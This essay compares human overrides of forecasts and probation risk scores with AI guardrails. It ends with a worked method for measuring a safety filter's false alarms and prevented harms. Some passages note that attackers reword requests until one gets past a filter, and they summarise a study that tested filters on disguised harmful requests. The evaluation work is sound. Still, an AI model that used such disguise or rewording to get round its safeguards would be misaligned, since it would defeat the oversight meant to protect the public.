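The four-company data give good evidence that the manufacturers' managers had useful information. Among the products whose forecasts they raised, the software's figure was typically 9.8% too low, so they had picked the right products. After the change, the typical forecast was 9.4% too high, so they had raised the forecasts about twice as much as they should have. Among the products whose forecasts they lowered, the software's figure was typically 14.0% too high and the final figure 2.2% too low, so those adjustments were close to the right size. Fildes and colleagues calculated how much of each adjustment a company should keep, and the best formula kept 45% of an upward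 change and 99% of a downward one.

Some of that information may already have been in the sales records. The companies had not tuned their software well, and at two of them a forecast that simply repeated the latest sales figure did well in comparison. So part of what looks like market knowledge could be correction of poor software forecasts. That can't explain all of the improvement, because on the forecasts that the manufacturers' managers lowered, their average error was 26.6%, while repeating last month's sales would have given 41.4%.

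Optimism fits the asymmetry well. About two-thirds of the manufacturers' raised forecasts ended up too high, but fewer than half of the lowered ones did. Fildes and colleagues also checked whether managers had merely misjudged the timing of promotions. If sales had risen a month late, the next month's adjustment should usually have been in the right direction. But after an adjustment in the wrong direction, the next one was also wrong a third of the time, which is about the usual rate. It is harder to separate sincere optimism from pressure, because sales figures can't show whether a planner believed the forecast. The drug company preferred to forecast too high, and Petropoulos and colleagues note that planners sometimes change forecasts to match budgets or targets set by senior managers.

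The evidence that people react to noise comes mostly from laboratory experiments, where they adjust forecasts even when they have no extra information. In one experiment that Fildes and colleagues describe, people kept adjusting even though the screen showed that it was costing them money. The company data fit this explanation but don't prove it. Small upward adjustments went in the right direction only 55% of the time, barely better than chance. A consultant also told Fildes and Goodwin that people at review meetings change more of the forecasts that come up early, before they get tired.

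Franses and Legerstee (2009), in *Properties of expert adjustments of model-based SKU-level forecasts*, found that adjustments were largely predictable, with a forecaster's own previous adjustment having about three times as much weight as the model's past errors. This is another reason to doubt that private information explains most adjustments, since news should be harder to predict. A long promotion could justify similar adjustments for several months, but habit seems a likelier explanation for much of the predictability.

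### The retailer's forecasts were partly stock decisions

The retailer's upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%, and 83% of them produced a forecast above actual sales. But Fildes and Goodwin found that the staff were often estimating how much stock the company should hold rather than predicting sales.

A shop that expects to sell 500 units and stocks exactly 500 will run out about half the time. Its forecaster may therefore write down 550, a level that demand is unlikely to exceed. How far to go depends on costs, as it does with a guardrail's threshold. The cheapest stock level is the one that will be sufficient with probability

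cost of a lost sale ÷ (cost of a lost sale + cost of an unsold unit).

If a lost sale costs four times as much as an unsold unit, the shop should have enough stock to meet demand in 80% of weeks. Someone who chose that level perfectly every week would seem to over-forecast in about four weeks out of five. The retailer's 83% could therefore reflect a sensible policy, and the average percentage error is the wrong way to judge it.

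This explanation only partly excuses the retailer. Its staff called these figures forecasts, so colleagues could easily mistake them for likely sales. They had never worked out what risk of running out was acceptable, or checked whether their changes led to too much stock. The typical raised forecast exceeded sales by 39%, which is a lot of spare stock for one week. The explanation also does not fit the forecasts that the staff lowered, which typically ended about 4% below sales. A safe stock level should be above likely demand, even when it is lower than the software's figure. The staff seem to have estimated demand in some cases and safe stock levels in others.

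A company can also directly measure how adjustments affect the result it cares about, such as profit. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops in which letting merchants override forecasts raised profit by 4.92% on average.

### Later studies of sales forecasts

The largest challenge to the favourable result at the manufacturers comes from a database of drug-sales forecasts by experts in 35 countries. Franses and Legerstee (2010) concluded in *Do experts' adjustments on model-based SKU-level forecasts improve forecast quality?* that the experts' forecasts were at best as good as the model's and more often worse, because the experts gave their own contribution too much weight. Their follow-up, *Experts' adjustment to model-based SKU-level forecasts* (2011), found that adjustment reduced accuracy however far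 ahead the forecast was, though least at the longest distance. Shrinking the adjustments helped, which agrees with the British finding that the best formula kept less than half of an upward change.

The same researchers' findings on the size of adjustments are harder to reconcile with the British study. In *Combining SKU-level sales forecasts from models and experts* (Franses and Legerstee, 2011), the experts who deserved the most weight were experienced and departed only modestly from the model. Perhaps the studies address different questions. One manager's large changes may be better than the same manager's small ones, and both may be more reliable than the changes of a colleague who makes large ones all the time.

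Baker (2018), in *Effect of Override Size on Forecast Value Add*, studied 703 forecasts at a sporting-goods company. (Forecast value added is the change in error that one step of a forecasting process produces.) Downward overrides cut the average error from 180% to 69%, while upward ones increased it from 54% to 200%. Baker blames the upward overrides on pressure to match financial goals. The percentages surely exaggerate the contrast, for the reason that Davydenko and colleagues gave, and the software had left much more room for improvement on the forecasts that managers lowered. Baker also built a program to predict which overrides would reduce the error by more than five points. It was right about 80% of the time, a helpful but not dramatic improvement over always guessing the more common result, which would have been right about two-thirds of the time. The useful predictors were the accuracy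 of the original forecast, the direction of the change, and its size compared with the product's normal fluctuations.

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) is the broadest test so far, pooling about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. It found that adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were again more likely to reduce accuracy, while downward adjustments usually improved it, especially when they were large. There was only weak evidence that people made good use of information the software lacked. They appeared to respond instead to irrelevant or less informative signals, which weakens the more generous interpretation of the four-company results.

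People have less to correct when the forecasting software is better. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) analysed 30 million forecasts that an AI system made for a European retailer, each for one product in one shop on one day. Planners' adjustments did not improve accuracy on average. Large increases were common and often inaccurate, while large decreases were rarer and generally better. A university summary of the research, KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, reports that planners changed about 5% of the forecasts and that half of the changes helped. Planners tended to correct for weather and discounts that the AI had already taken into account. But when they had information that the AI could not have, such as news of a local event or a competitor's actions,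 the success rate could exceed 70%.

People also respond to the label "AI". *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) combined two laboratory experiments with about 575,000 observations from a retailer that was switching to AI forecasts. Managers made larger corrections after an AI system's errors than after equally bad errors by a traditional model, although they intervened less as the AI improved. An override rate may therefore reflect people's expectations of a system as well as its mistakes.

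The time horizon may matter for machine-learning forecasts too. In *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023) used a retail field experiment to study human intervention in such forecasts. They theorize that accuracy depends critically on how far ahead the forecast is and how uncertain it is.

### Weather forecasters

Meteorologists have a better record. They edit the output of computer models every day and soon find out whether they were right. In *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, Novak, Bailey and colleagues checked many years of American forecasts and found that human forecasters improved on the raw output of individual models. The improvement was 20–40% for short-range precipitation forecasts over two decades.

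A single uncorrected model is fairly easy to beat, however. Meteorologists can also correct a model by formula, using its past errors, and then average the corrected results of several models. Baars, Mass and Albright note in *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Versus Model Output Statistics* that such averages had done particularly well against people in forecasting contests. A formula can therefore make some of the same improvements that forecasters make to an uncorrected model's forecasts.

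When models improve suddenly, they can outperform human forecasters who still beat the older models, as happened with hurricanes. In the 2025 Atlantic season, the US National Hurricane Center's official track forecasts were better than the corrected consensus, a blend of the best physics-based models that its staff relied on most. But an AI model from Google DeepMind beat both at nearly every forecast period, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). CIRA's *New Publication*, a summary of the centre's own evaluation, says that the centre's track forecasts that year beat their 2020–2024 average at every lead time. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that DeepMind's model was again ahead of the official Atlantic forecast in early September 2026.

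These rankings do not show that editing the AI's track makes it worse, because the official forecast draws on many models. The National Weather Service says the centre began using the new AI systems as guidance during the 2025 season. To measure the effect of editing, someone would have to compare DeepMind's track before and after a forecaster changed it.

### How far the comparison with guardrails goes

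Guardrails and managers both change the output of a finished model, so evaluating either requires the base output, the delivered output and the outcome. Selection can also mislead in both cases, because the outputs that get changed may differ from the rest to begin with. At the manufacturers, the forecasts that managers left alone had a median error of 13.6%, compared with 17.6% after adjustment for those they raised and 15.7% for those they lowered. The managers had improved the forecasts they adjusted, which started with median errors above 20%, but someone who saw only the final figures might think that adjustment made them worse. *Phorecaster365 (2026)*, a design for a drug-sales forecasting system, therefore warns that a link between overrides and errors does not show that the reviewer caused the errors. The diverted tasks in the Fable 5 tests raised the same problem.

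The grocery study suggests asking what a guardrail can detect that the model can't. OpenAI's checks use recent account activity, which may reveal a pattern that a single request wouldn't show. A filter that reads only the same prompt as the model lacks this extra information, and it may block requests that the model would refuse anyway.

The findings about the direction and size of adjustments are less useful for guardrails. Guardrails nearly always push towards refusal, so they have no equivalent of raising versus lowering a forecast. A block also can't be partly applied, the way a company can keep 45% of a manager's adjustment. The nearest thing to a partial correction is falling back to a weaker model.

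Guardrails also often aim to prevent harm, so it is unfair to judge them on accuracy alone, as it was with the retailer's stock levels. But having a different aim does not by itself justify an override. The retailer's staff had never decided how often running out was acceptable, so nobody could say whether they held too much stock. Similarly, if a developer calls its filter deliberately cautious, outsiders cannot judge whether it succeeds unless they know what balance of misses and false alarms the developer wants.

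Guardrails also face attackers, whereas shoppers don't try to defeat a sales forecast. People who want dangerous help from a model keep rewording their requests until one gets through, so a guardrail's miss rate on last month's traffic may understate next month's. Managers' errors are more stable, and studies published almost twenty years apart found the same weakness in upward adjustments.

The most serious difference is that a firm learns its sales whichever forecast it used, so it can grade both forecasts against the same figure. This comparison is sometimes imperfect, because acting on a forecast can change the result. *Good intentions, unintended consequences (2024)*, which reports interviews about the harms of forecasting, gives the example of a marketing team that works for months to counteract a prediction of low demand. If the team succeeds, the original prediction will look wrong.

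The outcome of a blocked request is usually unknown. If a guardrail stops a question about a toxin, the company usually can't find out whether the user was a student or a poisoner, or what the user would have done with the answer. On mathematics and programming tests, an evaluator can mark the answers with and without the guardrail, just as the researchers in the four-company study compared two forecasts with one sales figure. The study's method can therefore measure how many correct answers are lost because of a guardrail, but not how many poisonings it prevents.

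## Do overrides that follow a written rule do better than discretionary ones?

The sales planners in the forecasting studies mostly decided case by case which figures to change. An organisation can instead write down in advance which cases call for an override, as an AI developer does when its filter sends all requests on a subject to a weaker model. A written rule treats similar cases alike, and anyone can check it against past records, so one might expect it to do better than case-by-case judgment. US federal probation allows a fairly direct comparison, because officers override the same risk score both by written rule and at their own discretion. The probation studies grew out of a much older dispute in psychology about formulas and experts.

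### Formulas and experts

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether an expert or a formula predicts people's behaviour more accurately when both have the same information. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, distinguish the two approaches by how they combine data. The clinical method relies on informal thought and sometimes discussion with colleagues, while the mechanical method follows a fixed procedure such as an equation. Recht (2025) points out in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that Meehl restricted the question to predictions with a few possible outcomes, such as whether a released prisoner will commit another crime. Meehl thought experts were indispensable for open-ended problems.

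The earliest favourable study Meehl found was a 1920s study of parole by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. Burgess scored 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age and whether he had held a job, as 0 or 1 and added up the scores. He compared this formula with the judgment of two prison psychiatrists on the records of 1,000 men. When the formula predicted success on parole, it was right 86% of the time, against 85% for the first psychiatrist and 80% for the second. When it predicted failure, it was right 51% of the time, against 30% and 51%. The formula roughly equalled the better psychiatrist on each kind of prediction, but neither psychiatrist equalled it on both. It also gave a prediction for every man, whereas the psychiatrists marked some as uncertain.

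Dawes, Faust and Meehl reviewed nearly 100 comparisons of expert judgment with formulas in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). They considered a comparison fair only if the expert and the formula had the same data and the formula was tested on cases that weren't used to build it. The formula did at least as well as the expert in almost every study.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 comparisons of formulas with expert judgment from research on health and behaviour, and found the formulas about 10% more accurate on average. By Recht's account, the formula was more accurate by at least five percentage points in 46% of the comparisons, the two methods were within about five points of each other in 48%, and the expert was clearly more accurate in fewer than 6%.

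An expert who can override a formula has an advantage over one whose judgments are only compared with the formula's, because they can see its answer and keep it unless they know something more. In principle, then, overrides should only improve on the formula.

### What an override has to add

Recht argues that the formula's success follows almost automatically from scoring predictions by their average accuracy. Take everyone with the same recorded data, and let *q* be the share of this group who reoffend. A forecaster gives each of them a probability *p*. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for a new offence and 0 for none, so lower is better. The group's average score is

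*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

Nobody can reduce the first part without more information. The second part is a penalty for departing from the group's rate. If 20% of the group reoffend, a forecast of 20% for everyone scores 0.16. If an officer raises some members' forecasts to 50% on a hunch that is unrelated to who reoffends, those members' average score rises by 0.09.

Suppose instead that the officer knows a fact that splits the group in half, with a rate of 10% in one half and 30% in the other. Using the separate rates lowers the average score by 0.01, which is the most the fact can contribute. That gain is small compared with the harm a bad hunch does.

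Recht does not conclude that people should always follow the formula. Scoring by averages leaves out benefits to the individual that a doctor or judge may consider, and formulas become less accurate as the population changes. But if someone defends an override as a better prediction, it is fair to score the override as a prediction.

### Broken legs

Meehl described a case in which a person should obviously override the formula. A professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, so a formula predicts a 90% chance for this Friday. An observer knows that the professor has just broken a leg and lowers the chance to nearly zero. A broken leg is too rare to appear in the formula's data, and it almost guarantees that the professor won't go.

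A good formula, however, has few real exceptions. Suppose it gives the right yes-or-no answer in 900 of 1,000 cases. A skilled expert catches half of the 100 errors but also wrongly overrides one in ten of the right answers. The expert then corrects 50 answers and spoils 90, so accuracy falls from 90% to 86%. To improve accuracy, the expert must be right in more than half of the cases they override.

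Dawes, Faust and Meehl reported that experts who could override a formula found too many exceptions and spoiled more correct answers than they fixed. The arithmetic is probably part of the reason. Another part may be that almost everyone has some striking feature, but few of these features matter as much to a prediction as a broken leg. Dawes and colleagues thought that experts might gain an advantage if they overrode the formula less often, but they knew of little research on the idea. When experts claimed that a case was different, Meehl's answer was to count how often such claims turned out to be right.

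### Two kinds of override in federal probation

American probation officers supervise people who have left federal prison or received probation instead of a prison sentence. An officer scores each person using the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which has 15 predictors of reoffending that cover criminal history, education and employment, substance abuse, social networks, and attitudes. The total ranges from 0 to 18 and places the person at low, low/moderate, moderate or high risk. This risk level guides how closely the officer supervises them.

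An officer may change the level with a supervisor's approval. Written policy lists four grounds for an override: a sex offence, persistent violence, severe mental illness, and youth combined with an extensive criminal history. An override for any other reason is discretionary, and the officer must justify it in writing. The officer also decides whether to make an override on the four policy grounds, so policy overrides are not fully automatic.

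Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten (2016), in *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, followed 58,524 people for a year after their assessments. Officers overrode 9.4% of the risk levels, and only 2% of these overrides lowered the level. About two-thirds of the overrides were based on a written policy. Officers overrode the level for 77% of people convicted of sex offences, usually raising it to the highest.

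If the overrides had improved the predictions, people whom officers moved to a higher level should have had higher arrest rates than others with the same original level. The table gives arrest rates within 12 months. "Other policy" combines overrides for violence, mental illness and youth.

| Original level | No override | Sex-offence policy | Other policy | Discretionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.0% | 4% | 8% | 3% |
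| Low/moderate | 10.9% | 9% | 13% | 13% |
| Moderate | 21.0% | 21% | 22% | 19% |

People whose original level was high had an arrest rate of 32.0%. The rate was much lower in every overridden group, even though officers had moved many of these people to high. People whom officers moved from low to high had an arrest rate of 4.2%, almost the same as people they left at low.

Only the other-policy group shows a clear sign of useful information. Low-level people in this group had twice the usual arrest rate, and with 285 of them, this is unlikely to be chance. People with discretionary overrides had a slightly higher rate than people without overrides in the middle row (13% compared with 10.9%), but slightly lower rates in the other two rows.

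Overrides also doubled the share of the caseload at the highest level, from 5.7% to 11.4%, while the arrest rate at that level fell from 32% to about 22%, judging by the study's counts. The moderate level had an arrest rate of about 20% after the overrides, so the top two levels hardly differed in arrest rate.

Downward overrides may have been more accurate. Officers lowered 20 people from moderate to low/moderate, and two of them (10%) were arrested, a rate that fits the new level. That would agree with the sales forecasts, where downward changes did better, but 20 people is a small sample.

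### Could closer supervision explain the low arrest rates?

Officers gave more attention to the people they moved up. People moved from low to high had 3.1 supervision contacts a month, counting calls to employers and relatives, compared with 1.1 for those left at low. People moved up from low were also five times as likely to receive treatment under a contract with the probation office. Perhaps they were dangerous, and the extra attention kept them out of trouble.

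Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) reject this explanation in *Risk Assessment Overrides* because the overall arrest rate of the overridden group is the same whether the group is sorted by original or final level. That argument fails because both calculations cover the same people after the same supervision, so the rate has to be the same.

The pattern in the 2016 figures is a better reason for doubt. If everyone whom officers moved to the highest level really had a 32% risk, supervision must have cut that risk by 87% for people who started at low, 66% for those who started at low/moderate and 34% for those who started at moderate. It is hard to believe that each group would then happen to end up at almost exactly the same rate as people who started at its level and had no override. Closer supervision could still have had a smaller effect, since it could prevent some crimes and also lead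 officers to discover others.

### How well the levels rank people

The 2020 study covers 259,571 people over two years, probably including most of those in the 2016 study, so the two are not independent. Officers overrode 10.6% of the levels, and about 99% of the changes were upward. Yet the people whose levels they changed had a lower arrest rate than the whole caseload (15.0% compared with 18.9%). Many had started at the low level, which has the most room to move up.

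Cohen and colleagues compare the risk levels before and after overrides using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen person who was later arrested had a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person who was not, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Suppose police later arrest two of five people. The two who are arrested had levels of moderate and low/moderate, and the other three had levels of low, low and low/moderate. Pairing each arrested person with each unarrested person gives six pairs. The arrested person has the higher level in five pairs, and the sixth is a tie, so the AUC is 5.5 ÷ 6, or 0.92. If an officer moves one of the people at low to high, that person outranks both arrested people, and the AUC falls to 0.58. If the officer moves all five people to high, every pair is a tie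 and the AUC is 0.5.

| Kind of override | People | AUC of original levels | AUC of final levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex-offence policy | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policy | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

Overrides that followed a written rule did no better than discretionary ones. One written policy damaged the ranking far more than any other override, and the other written policies damaged it about as much as officers' discretion did. The difference between losses of 0.03 and 0.04 is too small to matter, especially with fewer than 2,000 people in the smaller group.

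The sex-offence policy put 93% of these people at the same level, which would push the AUC within the group towards 0.5 even if they all belonged at the top. The fall to 0.51 therefore cannot prove on its own that the policy overstated their risk. Their arrest rates are stronger evidence of this, because they were close to those of other people with the same original levels.

The effect on the whole caseload is much smaller, just as the fall on GPQA barely moved the Vals Index. The AUC for everyone, calculated from the arrest rates and counts in the 2016 study, is about 0.70 before overrides and 0.67 after.

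### Why discretion added so little

Officers' written explanations suggest one reason their judgment did not help. In the 2020 study, substance abuse was the most common reason for a discretionary override, at 25%, and more than half of the reasons concerned things the instrument already measures. Officers may have thought the instrument gave these factors too little weight, but counting the same drug problem twice adds no information, and the formula's weights at least have a record that someone can check.

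Some reasons for overrides were unrelated to risk. Electronic monitoring and collecting fines take up an officer's time, and officers may have assigned a higher level to reflect that workload. The distinction between policy and discretionary overrides was also unclear. In 2016 Cohen and colleagues found that 45% of the overrides recorded as discretionary cited a policy ground, and they moved these to the policy group before calculating the results.

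A bias towards caution does not fully explain why overrides can make predictions worse. The 2020 study describes Canadian research by Guay and Parent in which most overrides (144 of 237) lowered the risk level, yet the AUC for the people concerned still fell. By contrast, McCafferty's study of about 11,000 young people in Ohio found only a small decline that could have been due to chance.

Cohen and colleagues still advise against banning overrides, because officers who could never depart from the score might ignore the assigned level in practice or enter false answers to get the level they wanted. They recommend using overrides sparingly and cite the instruments' developers, who suggest keeping the rate below 10%, perhaps even at 2–3%.

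### Likelihood and severity

The best defence of the sex-offence policy is that it may be meant to limit harm rather than to predict arrest. A new sexual assault does far more harm than a minor drug offence, so even a small chance of an assault may justify closer supervision than a large chance of a drug offence. Someone who holds this view can accept every arrest rate in the 2016 table and still support the policy.

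The defence depends on how much more a sexual crime counts than a minor one. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a low-level person with a sex conviction has a 1% chance of arrest in a year for a sexual crime and a 3% chance for a minor one. A high-level person has a 32% chance of arrest, all for minor crimes. If a sexual crime counts 50 times as much as a minor one, the expected harm is 0.01 × 50 + 0.03 = 0.53 for the first person and 0.32 for the second, so the policy is right to put the first person at the top. If it counts 10 times as much, the first figure drops to 0.13 and the policy is wrong. The two figures are equal when a sexual crime counts 29 times as much.

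To test the defence, researchers would need the rate of serious crimes among people with sex convictions and among other people with the same score. They would also need an explicit weight for severity and evidence that closer supervision prevents those crimes. Arrest records are an imperfect source for the crime rates because many sexual crimes never lead to an arrest.

The 2016 study partly tests this, since it counts arrests for violent crimes separately. Those arrests also followed the original level: the rate was 0.6% for people originally at low, whether officers left them there or moved them to high, and 8.7% for people who were at high from the start. But the figures combine all kinds of override, and they group sexual assault with robbery and other violence. The 0.6% for people moved from low to high is only about eight arrests, so a difference in sexual crimes could easily go unnoticed.

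Canadian researchers have measured sexual reoffending separately from other reoffending. Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012) studied people convicted of sex offences, of whom 44.1% reoffended in some way, 12.34% violently and 3.73% sexually. A general risk score predicted all three about equally well, with AUCs of 0.77, 0.74 and 0.74. According to Cohen and colleagues, overrides made the predictions worse on every measure of reoffending, and a smaller study of young people by Schmidt and colleagues had the same result.

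This is strong evidence against the idea that overrides identify who will commit another sexual crime. It doesn't quite refute the severity defence, which requires only that people with sex convictions, as a group, commit such crimes at a higher rate than other people with the same scores. A comparison that includes only people with sex convictions can't test that.

Even if the defence succeeds, it does not justify putting nearly everyone at the same level. When the possible crimes are equally serious, the people most likely to commit them still need the most attention. In the 2020 data, two-year arrest rates among people with sex-offence overrides ranged from 6.5% for those with low scores to 25.0% for those with moderate ones, but the policy treated these groups mostly alike. A separate scale for severity would preserve the difference in risk. The federal system moved towards this in 2017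 by adding an assessment of violence to the instrument.

The written policy is based on a different argument. It tells officers to override the score when they think it misjudges the risk of reoffending, and it recommends the highest level for sex offences as a temporary precaution during a thorough review. Officers are then supposed to lower the level of anyone who turns out not to need it. How well the policy works as a precaution depends on how quickly they do this, and neither federal study measures that.

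### When a written rule adds information

The formulas that beat experts mostly drew on records of past outcomes, so Meehl's evidence does not support a rule merely because it is written down. Recht notes that many mechanical rules have nothing to do with statistics, such as the income threshold for a tax credit. A policy that puts a whole category at the highest level may be as much a guess as an officer's hunch, and it applies that guess thousands of times.

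A written rule improves a prediction only if people who meet its condition have a different outcome rate from other people with the same score. A rule that overrides the score for substance abuse does not meet this requirement because the score already includes substance abuse. People with a sex conviction had about the same overall arrest rate as others at their risk level, even though the conviction may be information the score lacks. People who meet the criteria for violence, mental illness or youth do have a different outcome rate from others with the same score, at least among people with low scores.

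The size of the change also has to fit the information. In the other-policy group, 8% of people at the low level were arrested. That is closer to the usual rate at low/moderate (10.9%) than at low (4.0%), so moving them up one level was about right. Officers did so in 59% of these cases and moved the rest up two or three levels, which was too far.

Guardrails that block a whole subject raise the same problem as the sex-offence policy. Anthropic's original biology classifier for Fable 5, for example, ignored most of what a request's wording can reveal about its purpose. The severity of the possible harm may justify that, as it may in probation, but a rule that distinguishes between requests within the subject can keep much of the protection while blocking fewer harmless requests.

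A written rule has one clear advantage over discretion, which is that an evaluator can apply it to old records and see which cases it would have changed. The federal courts eventually revised their policy after research found that the instrument predicted reoffending among people with sex convictions, and that many of them had lower arrest rates than the general caseload. Officers must now complete a background investigation before they assign the supervision level.

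## How can one measure what each layer adds?

The probation researchers scored the same people's risk levels before and after an override. Sales forecasters routinely make this kind of comparison at every stage of a forecast and call the change in error *forecast value added*. *FVA* (Gilliland, 2013) sets out the method. It also works for AI systems, but is harder to apply when several layers catch the same things.

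### Forecast value added, step by step

The company saves each product's weekly forecast after every stage and adds the actual sales once it knows them. A hundred products over 52 weeks give 5,200 records. Each record also includes a naive forecast, which repeats the last known sales figure. The company then scores all the forecasts against the actual sales and subtracts each stage's average error from the previous stage's.

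Suppose the errors come out as follows.

| Stage | Average error | Compared with the previous stage | Compared with the naive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive forecast | 25% | | |
| Software's forecast | 20% | 5 points better | 5 points better |
| After the managers' override | 30% | 10 points worse | 5 points worse |

The software improved accuracy by five points and the managers then reduced it by ten, so the company would have forecast more accurately by copying last month's sales. You can't tell this from the final error of 30% alone, because 30% might be excellent for a product with erratic sales.

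SAS, a software company, compares the naive forecast to the placebo in a drug trial. The comparison is fair only if both forecasts were made at the same time. *Forecast Value Added Q&A (Part 4)* (Gilliland, 2013) gives the example of a company whose goods take four months to arrive from overseas. It should compare the forecast it made four months ahead with a naive forecast based on the sales figure from that time.

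Gilliland reports that at the consumer-goods company Newell Rubbermaid, the software's forecast was five points better than the naive forecast, and overrides then made it two points worse. SAS reports a gain of five points and a loss of three at a large consumer-products company, quite possibly the same one. Because an average can hide differences between products, Newell Rubbermaid's analysts also plotted the results for each product and found that the software had done considerably worse than the naive forecast for many of them.

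### Objections to the method

The main published critique is *A Critical Evaluation of the Assumptions of Forecast Value Added* (Doherty, 2024). Both sides have a commercial interest. Doherty works for Lokad, which sells software that automates stock decisions, and Gilliland worked for SAS, which sells forecasting software.

Doherty argues that the method can't distinguish insight from luck. For example, a marketing manager raises the forecast for apples because of a new slogan, and sales rise, but perhaps for some other reason. This objection is fair for a single forecast but much weaker for thousands. Random changes up and down make a forecast less accurate on average, so overrides that keep reducing the error must contain some information, or at least correct a steady bias in the software. The reason for the improvement still matters for predicting whether it will last. Gilliland also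 warns that small differences may be due to chance, but the basic report has no error bars.

A more serious objection is that better accuracy doesn't necessarily make or save money. Lokad hosted a debate on this between its chief executive, Joannes Vermorel, and Jeff Baker, a supply-chain consultant and teacher. Vermorel pointed out that if a supplier only accepts large orders, a 60% accurate forecast and a 90% accurate one may lead to the same purchase. For a product that rarely sells, the most accurate forecast is often zero, but a shop that followed it would never stock the product. Baker cited a survey of eight consumer-goods companies in which, for every billion dollars of revenue, each 1% reduction in error saved about $1.7 million in costs from forecasting too high and about $1 million in costs from forecasting too low.

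The method works with any measure of performance, which is a better answer to Vermorel's examples than an average saving, which doesn't address them. A company can work out what it would have ordered under each forecast and compare the costs, though this takes more effort than comparing percentages.

Doherty also objects that the method evaluates single-number forecasts and ignores uncertainty. Baker replied that forecasters can add a range around each number, and mentioned a variant for forecasts that give probabilities. Another worry is that departments may change forecasts just to look useful. But Gilliland reports that the mattress company Tempur-Pedic stopped requiring salespeople to adjust every forecast and instead challenged them to beat the computer's forecasts, which reduced pointless changes.

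The journal Foresight published the critique with five commentaries, including one called "FVA Remains Relevant and Valuable". Even Doherty accepts the method as a one-time check on overconfident planners. The dispute is mostly about whether companies should keep collecting overrides every month, which matters little to someone who wants to know what an existing layer does.

### A worked example for a guardrail

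A guardrail's misses and false alarms can do very different amounts of harm, so an evaluator needs at least two measures: accuracy on harmless requests and the number of harmful requests the system complies with.

In a hypothetical test with 10,000 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones, a model with no filter answers 9,000 of the harmless requests correctly and complies with 60 of the harmful ones. A filter flags 200 of the harmless requests, 180 of which the model would have answered correctly. It also flags 90 of the harmful requests, including 54 of the 60 the model would have complied with. Flagged requests go to a fallback model, which answers 140 of the 200 harmless ones correctly and refuses all 90 harmful ones.

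With the filter but no fallback, the system loses the 180 correct answers, which leaves 8,820. Adding the fallback recovers 140, for a total of 8,960.

| | Model alone | Filter, no fallback | Filter and fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to harmless requests | 9,000 | 8,820 | 8,960 |
| Accuracy (refusals count as failures) | 90.0% | 88.2% | 89.6% |
| Harmful requests answered | 60 | 6 | 6 |

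The filter lowers accuracy by 1.8 points and prevents 54 harmful answers. The fallback recovers 1.4 of those points, for a net reduction of 0.4 points.

The filter raised 290 flags, and 54 of them, or 19%, prevented a harmful answer. Another 36 correctly flagged harmful requests, but the model would have refused those anyway. An evaluator who counted every correct flag would get 90 of 290, or 31%, and overstate what the filter added.

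A random filter is a useful placebo here too. If it flagged 290 of the 10,100 requests, it would stop fewer than two of the 60 harmful answers on average. The real filter stops 54, which is far more than chance would explain.

Whether the protection justifies the loss of correct answers depends partly on how common harmful requests are. In this test, the system with fallback loses 40 correct answers and prevents 54 harmful ones. If real traffic contained one harmful request for every 10,000 harmless ones, the same filter, with the same error rates, would lose about 74 correct answers for each harmful one it prevented.

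### Accuracy on the flagged requests

The overall loss of 0.4 points comes from a much larger loss on a small share of the requests, as with Fable 5's index scores. Accuracy falls from 90% to 70% on the 200 harmless requests that the filter flagged and stays at 90% on the other 9,800. If fallback is off, accuracy on the flagged requests falls to zero.

A different filter could produce the same overall loss by flagging 4,000 harmless requests and lowering average accuracy on them by one point. That filter would slightly inconvenience many people, whereas the first gives a few people much worse answers. Readers can tell the two apart only if the evaluator reports the number of harmless requests flagged and the accuracy on them before and after filtering.

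Even the fall from 180 correct answers to 140 is a net figure, because the fallback model may get some requests right that the first model got wrong. To count the gains and losses separately, the evaluator needs both models' answers to each flagged request.

### Who produced the refusals?

In the example, the guarded system refused 94 of the 100 harmful requests. The model alone refused 40, so the filter added 54 refusals, or 57% of the total. Counting refusals by the layer that made them would attribute 96% to the filter, because it flagged 90 of the 94, including some that the model alone also refused.

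In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) separated the filter's refusals from the model's in real systems. An evaluator can count the filter's refusals exactly, because they all use one fixed message, and then count the model's among the rest. The team put the same text filter in front of two models and tested them on disguised harmful requests. The filter produced none of the refusals when the harmful content was somewhere it couldn't read, and 41–45% of them when it read the disguised requests as an attacker would send them. Its share rose to 99% when the evaluators also gave it the undisguised version of each request, which a filter in use never receives.

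The total number of refusals can hide this. In another comparison, one guarded system refused 100 of 100 harmful requests and another refused 91. The filter produced 99 of the first system's refusals and none of the second's.

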